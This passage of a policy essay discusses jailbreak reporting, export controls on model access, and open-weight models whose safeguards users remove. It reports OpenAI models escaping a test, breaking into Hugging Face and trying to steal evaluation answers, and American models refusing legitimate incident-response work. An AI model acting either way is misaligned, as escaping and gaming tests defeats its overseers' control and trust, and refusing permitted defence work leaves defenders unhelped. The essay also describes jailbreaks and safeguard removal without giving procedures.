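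This last rule would have decided the Fable 5 case. If an assessor accepted Anthropic's finding that older models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0. If Sacks was right that the jailbreak produced a weapon other models could not, the capability gain would be high, and the assessor would have to consider the remaining axes. Breadth would probably still score low, since the report covered a narrow set of tasks. Ease of weaponization would score in the middle because of the manual steps. Discoverability is harder to judge, because the report was private but an ordinary programmer might stumble on a similar request. The two sides could have tested most of their disagreement in an afternoon by giving the same code to several models.

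A jailbreak's severity also depends on when it happens. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would be severe. One that let a model find the same flaw today would score zero, because every scanner now detects it.

That is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but it gives companies an excuse. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models would be rated less severe, even though attackers are better equipped. Companies would also be scoring their own products. CNAS would instead have the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and recommend a proportionate response. This would be more independent, though the center is part of the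 Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law fits the order poorly. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted nearly all foreigners. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations apply only to a "release" of technology or source code. Fable 5's users exchange messages with the model but never see its code or weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

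The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model enough questions and training another model on the replies. The essay compares this to turning object code back into source code, which a skilled programmer can do with a lot of work. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so it would be odd if the possibility of distillation made every conversation with a model an export.

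In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a theory more favorable to the government, under which a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. This could justify restricting dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if existing law clearly covered such access.

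A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left a judge little reason to decide the question, much as new rules had done in the encryption cases in 2000. The threat is still useful to the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with officials before release. Someone familiar with the dispute described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

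### What happens to the next report

The government acted against the company whose model Amazon's researchers and Pliny had attacked. It did not punish the researchers or, as far as is known, Pliny. If a company receives 100 jailbreak reports a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an order like the one in June, the chance of at least one order is 63 per cent. That company has a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but also to discourage reports, bind the people who make them to secrecy and avoid putting its own findings in writing.

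A researcher who privately reports a jailbreak to the government might cause everyone, including themselves, to lose a useful tool. A competitor could also use such a report to harm the company. But a researcher whom a company ignores can now go to the government, and the possibility of official action could work like the deadline in coordinated disclosure. For that, companies need a predictable period in which to respond, and Anthropic was given 90 minutes.

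Independent experts may also hesitate to get involved. Axios reported that officials were describing the outside researcher Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". There is no good count of jailbreak reports before and after June, so nobody can say whether people have become less willing to file them.

The order did lead to one improvement: Anthropic set up a programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other companies about the same problem, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but point out that Anthropic's paid programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still forbids participants to discuss even repaired ones without permission. They think outside pressure explains the difference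 better than the level of danger does. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the same pressure now gives every American company reason to block too much, to avoid an order of its own.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic provided any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that such problems take long-term work, so a programme for individual reports is the wrong remedy. That may be true of the underlying weakness, but a company can still block a particular technique in the meantime.

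OpenAI's bounty also requires secrecy. Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous until the company fixes it. But the agreements have no end date, and it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. People who won't sign have no safe way to report the most dangerous jailbreaks, and many jailbreakers post theirs on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, but the terms they quote support the complaint.

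They want secrecy agreements to cover the prompts and the harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected companies about the flaw. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, score them on a common scale, notify every affected company at once and pay the finder from a shared fund.

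CERT/CC already does similar work for ordinary software but doesn't pay bounties. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. It gives independent jailbreakers a recognised place to send reports, but AI companies don't have to respond.

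## People who modify AI models that anyone can download

An AI company can block a jailbreak or close the jailbreaker's account, but not once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model and changed it. The altered copy runs on the user's own machine, where the company can't patch it, see what people ask it or switch it off. Almost anyone with some technical skill can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and once one person shares the result, others can download it without repeating the work.

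Open-weight models are also catching up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use that time, and the best closed models, to prepare before similar skills become available without safeguards.

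### Thousands of altered models

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The practice is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous it is. It probably includes many small models and near-duplicates, and most people who download these models may want nothing more harmful than uncensored fiction.

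Some of the models are plainly for hacking. In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including another altered GLM-5.3. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will help people both write and analyse ransomware, so its design is weak evidence of its purpose. German judges had the same difficulty with hacking tools. An uploader can also make a model look more innocent by changing its title.

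Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He calls the safeguards censorship. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but thought offering finished copies to everyone was different. This distinction matters because many would-be attackers are not very determined, as the customers of booters showed.

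### What the original developer can do

The company that trains a model has the most control over it, but only until it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports this restriction and says the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing. Software makers usually get longer than that, 45 to 90 days, to repair a single flaw.

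American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced its first controls on model weights, but exempted any model that its developer had published without restrictions. The department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". Closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations were also exempt, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

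Under a US export rule, a company would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to some foreign customers, but not to publish the same model for anyone to download. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The exemption resembles the 2000 exemption for public encryption code and has a similar justification, since a licence is of little use once everyone has the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, such as the period before release. During that period, the Commerce Department might try to stop an American company from publishing weights by sending it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The company could challenge the letter in court, and a letter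 sent after publication would accomplish nothing.

### Hosts, cloud companies and chip sellers

A site that hosts models can remove a file within minutes, and officials know whom to contact. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that Hugging Face may delete content and close accounts, and that uploaders must act beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material.

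The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosts to deal with reports of illegal content, but a model is not illegal merely because it no longer refuses requests. American law generally protects websites from civil claims over what users post, though it is uncertain how far this protection extends to AI models. Neither law requires a host to check what a model can do before offering it for download.

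Removal also tends to move models instead of eliminating them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised on Discord to save the models and re-uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hosts can still make altered models harder to find for casual users who would never join a Discord archive.

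Companies that sell computing power have leverage over people who want to run the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need 160 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good gaming card has, so many hobbyists would have to rent a machine. But the American proposal for identity checks on cloud customers never became a final rule.

American export controls on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models, which might reduce the number that anyone can download. The controls don't affect models that are already public, and smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

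### When a hobbyist counts as a developer

Most AI laws put their duties on developers, so how they treat someone who modifies a model depends on whether that person counts as a developer. Legislators usually decide this by the amount of computing power or money involved.

| Rule | When someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under guidelines of July 2025 | The change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original |
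| California's SB 53 | The person uses more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The person spends at least $10 million on computing power for the change |

If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a leading AI chip running at roughly 10^15 operations a second would need about 106 years to perform a third as many. It would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards in an afternoon would use far less computation than either amount.

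The thresholds have a sensible purpose, since without them a student who adapts a model to answer chemistry homework questions might have to publish a safety plan. But they assume that the risk of a change grows with the computing power it takes. Removing safeguards is a clear exception, because it can add a lot of risk with little computing power.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft from June 2026 closely follows the approach of the California and New York laws, with transparency reports, incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million a day. These rules might make a large company think harder before publishing a model's weights, but they don't apply to the person who downloads the weights.

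SB 1047 would have dealt with the gap by holding the original developer responsible. Someone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model would have had no duties under the bill, while the company that trained it would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause catastrophic harm. Critics objected that no company can foresee everything strangers will do with a published model. Companies cannot foresee most changes, but they can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards.

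Criminal law covers some people these size rules leave out. Britain's proposed offence for AI image generators would apply to a model of any size. Its existing law on hacking tools could cover someone who supplies an altered model, and advertising the model for "offensive" use would help show what the supplier expected. Someone who posts a general-purpose model without safeguards and says nothing about its use is much harder to charge. As of December 2026, no government was widely known to have prosecuted anyone simply for removing a model's safeguards.

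People who *use* an altered model to commit fraud or hack into a computer break ordinary laws, but police often have nothing to investigate until there is a victim.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The duties they describe apply to developers of advanced models, and they mention none for individuals who modify a published one.

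Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. This could be a strong control on open weights, because officials could refuse a release before the weights were public. Its effect on hobbyists would depend on whether an altered copy counted as a new model. If it did, reviewing 6,500 copies at 40 hours each would take about 144 people a full year, and officials would see only the copies whose makers had applied.

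The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three. One sponsor of the July version said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That version would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

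The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor could reasonably ask whether publishing a model's weights would create such a risk once strangers had altered the model. Other parts of the bill suit closed models better. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that companies would have to report unauthorised access to their weights, which has no meaning for a company that has given everybody access.

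Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It is unclear how this would apply if a stranger removed a model's safeguards and told it to attack someone, since the user would have intended the attack. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, and on AISI's estimate open-weight models could by then have caught up with today's best closed ones.

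An earlier bill was more explicit about open weights. It would have prohibited companies from deploying the largest models, including by open-source release, unless they took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This bill, too, defined size by the computing power used in training.

### American and Chinese moves in July 2026

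American law has limited influence over open-weight models because the most capable ones are Chinese. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order against Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. According to Lawfare, the company advertised it as a model users could run on their own hardware without worrying about borders. The licence also gives Z.ai little basis for suing someone who removes the safeguards.

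In July, American and Chinese officials signalled that they might restrict open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying American models through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Chinese government was reportedly considering its own export restrictions on open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, predicted that the period of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending.

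The American complaint was mainly about stolen technology, and the proposed punishment fits that complaint better than the problem of misuse. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but would not in itself stop an American from downloading its models. Uren quotes experts who doubted that distillation explained how good Moonshot's latest model was.

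A Chinese restriction could do more, because Beijing has authority over the companies before they publish. Uren thinks the government will become uncomfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But the government has also promoted AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies gain foreign users by giving models away. Whatever Beijing was considering in July did not stop the releases that followed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and in November Stokel-Walker found altered versions of new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek on Hugging Face.

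### Are weights speech?

If an American law required permission to publish model weights, someone would probably challenge it as a prior restraint, as Bernstein and Junger challenged the encryption rules. Those cases were about source code, which programmers write for one another to read, but nobody reads weights that way.

Rozenshtein argues that publishing a model's weights is not generally protected speech, because weights serve mainly to make a machine do something. He compares the source code of a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with its weights, a list of numbers that even an expert can't interpret by looking at them.

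Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might interfere with people's right to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would interfere with players' rights. But most people can use models without the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest regulation, and Weidmann, who regards safeguards as censorship, could perhaps make that argument. Rozenshtein thinks the government would still win if its restriction passed the test that the judge applied to Karn's disk.

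Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D* by comparing weights to object code, which the majority in Bernstein's appeal declined to rule on. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, discuss and teach them.

Even if model weights counted as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. They think a court would let the government classify AI research as secret only if publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. On this view, Congress could more easily regulate the release of a model than the publication of a paper explaining how to build one.

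The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the US government that took the opposing view, and many civil-liberties groups and academics signed it. The signatories warned that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional because they hinder scientific dialogue. This argument is strongest for researchers and weaker for someone who posts a ready-made hacking assistant. A scientist who wants to check a colleague's claim about a model's inner workings may need the weights, and AISI says that some safety research requires them.

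No court has settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that legislators should not wait for an answer, and that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections either way. The obvious protections are the ones Fletcher found missing from the encryption rules: clear criteria, a short deadline and quick review by a judge.

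A tool for removing safeguards, unlike the models people make with it, is ordinary source code, which *Junger* protects. The government might therefore find it easier to restrict thousands of altered models than the short program that produced them. It could still try to restrict the program, since the courts upheld the order against DeCSS in Corley's case despite a similar objection.

### The case that controls will fail again

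People who oppose restrictions on open weights often point to the encryption rules, which failed to stop PGP from spreading and left weak encryption in software. They expect controls on AI to have similar results.

Their strongest evidence is that the technology is also available from abroad. Foreign encryption was widely available by the end of the 1990s, and in 2026 the leading open-weight models were already foreign. Just Security published an essay arguing that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, but would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models, leaving them dependent on Chinese companies for updates and technical standards. Another essay there, on export controls, argues that limits on public information would be "porous and ineffective".

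Broad controls might also make altered models harder to track. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that developers may move to countries with looser rules, and officials would then know less about where models go. Hugging Face is at least a public website run by a company. If altered models moved to private file-sharing networks, nobody could count them as Stokel-Walker did, and there would be no moderator to complain to.

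Restrictions could also harm defenders. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face and tried to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking. To investigate, Hugging Face had to show an AI model real attack commands, but the leading American models refused to help because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. Uren reports that the model helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

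This is a good example of the harm that strict safeguards can do, but it doesn't show that everyone needs an unrestricted model. AI companies could give verified investigators access to models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A small charity or an independent researcher might still struggle to get approved in the middle of an attack, whereas an open-weight model requires no approval.

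In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes from a joint warning by the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies that these agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking skills from bad actors. If the agencies are right, governments should focus on repairing systems.

### The case that AI is different

AI models differ most from encryption software in what it takes to create them. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself on an ordinary computer, and a programmer with a textbook could write something similar. Training a leading AI model takes a data centre, a large staff and a lot of money, so a government can identify nearly everyone who might do it.

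Suppose five laboratories in the world can train a model with some dangerous skill, and each has a 30 per cent chance of publishing the weights within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 83 per cent. If three of the five agree not to publish, that chance falls to 51 per cent. Now suppose that a model is already public and 1,000 people could remove its safeguards, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so and posting the result. Even if each person's chance were halved, the chance of at least one altered copy would still be above 99 per cent.

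Governments could therefore reduce the risk considerably by controlling the laboratories, but very little by controlling the modifiers. If the two remaining laboratories are abroad, though, a single government can't bring the figure below 51 per cent. Training also gets cheaper over time, so the group able to produce a model of a given strength keeps growing.

Once a model is released, the expense of training it no longer keeps others from having it. In the 1990s, PGP was exported in printed books, which volunteers then scanned. GLM-5.3 is too large to export this way, since it would fill about 64 million pages at 5,000 parameters to a page, but a 160-gigabyte version would take less than half an hour to download on a fast home connection.

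The harm is also different, because encryption mostly protected its users, whereas an AI model without safeguards can carry out part of an attack. Stokel-Walker cites a September test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because a model may fail every time on the harder flaws.

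In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that carry out much of a break-in on their own. If the agents ran on a private machine, no AI company would notice. Saxe's argument is plausible given what attackers have already done with hosted models, but it is a forecast. Defenders can run the same models, and known flaws are dangerous only on unpatched machines.

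Many owners are slow to repair even well-known weaknesses in their software. The export-grade encryption code that lingered on web servers is an example, and it also shows that a bad export control can do lasting damage. The problem is worse for biological weapons. If a model helped someone make a new pathogen, defenders would need vaccines and treatments, and even the record-breaking COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. A government might therefore reasonably accept open models that are good at hacking but object to ones that are good at designing pathogens.

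Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks before releasing any model, open or closed. For an open-weight model, this could mean testing it with the safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them. A dangerous result might justify delaying the release or leaving certain skills out of the training. If a delay added six months to AISI's gap of four to seven months, defenders would have roughly twice as long to prepare.
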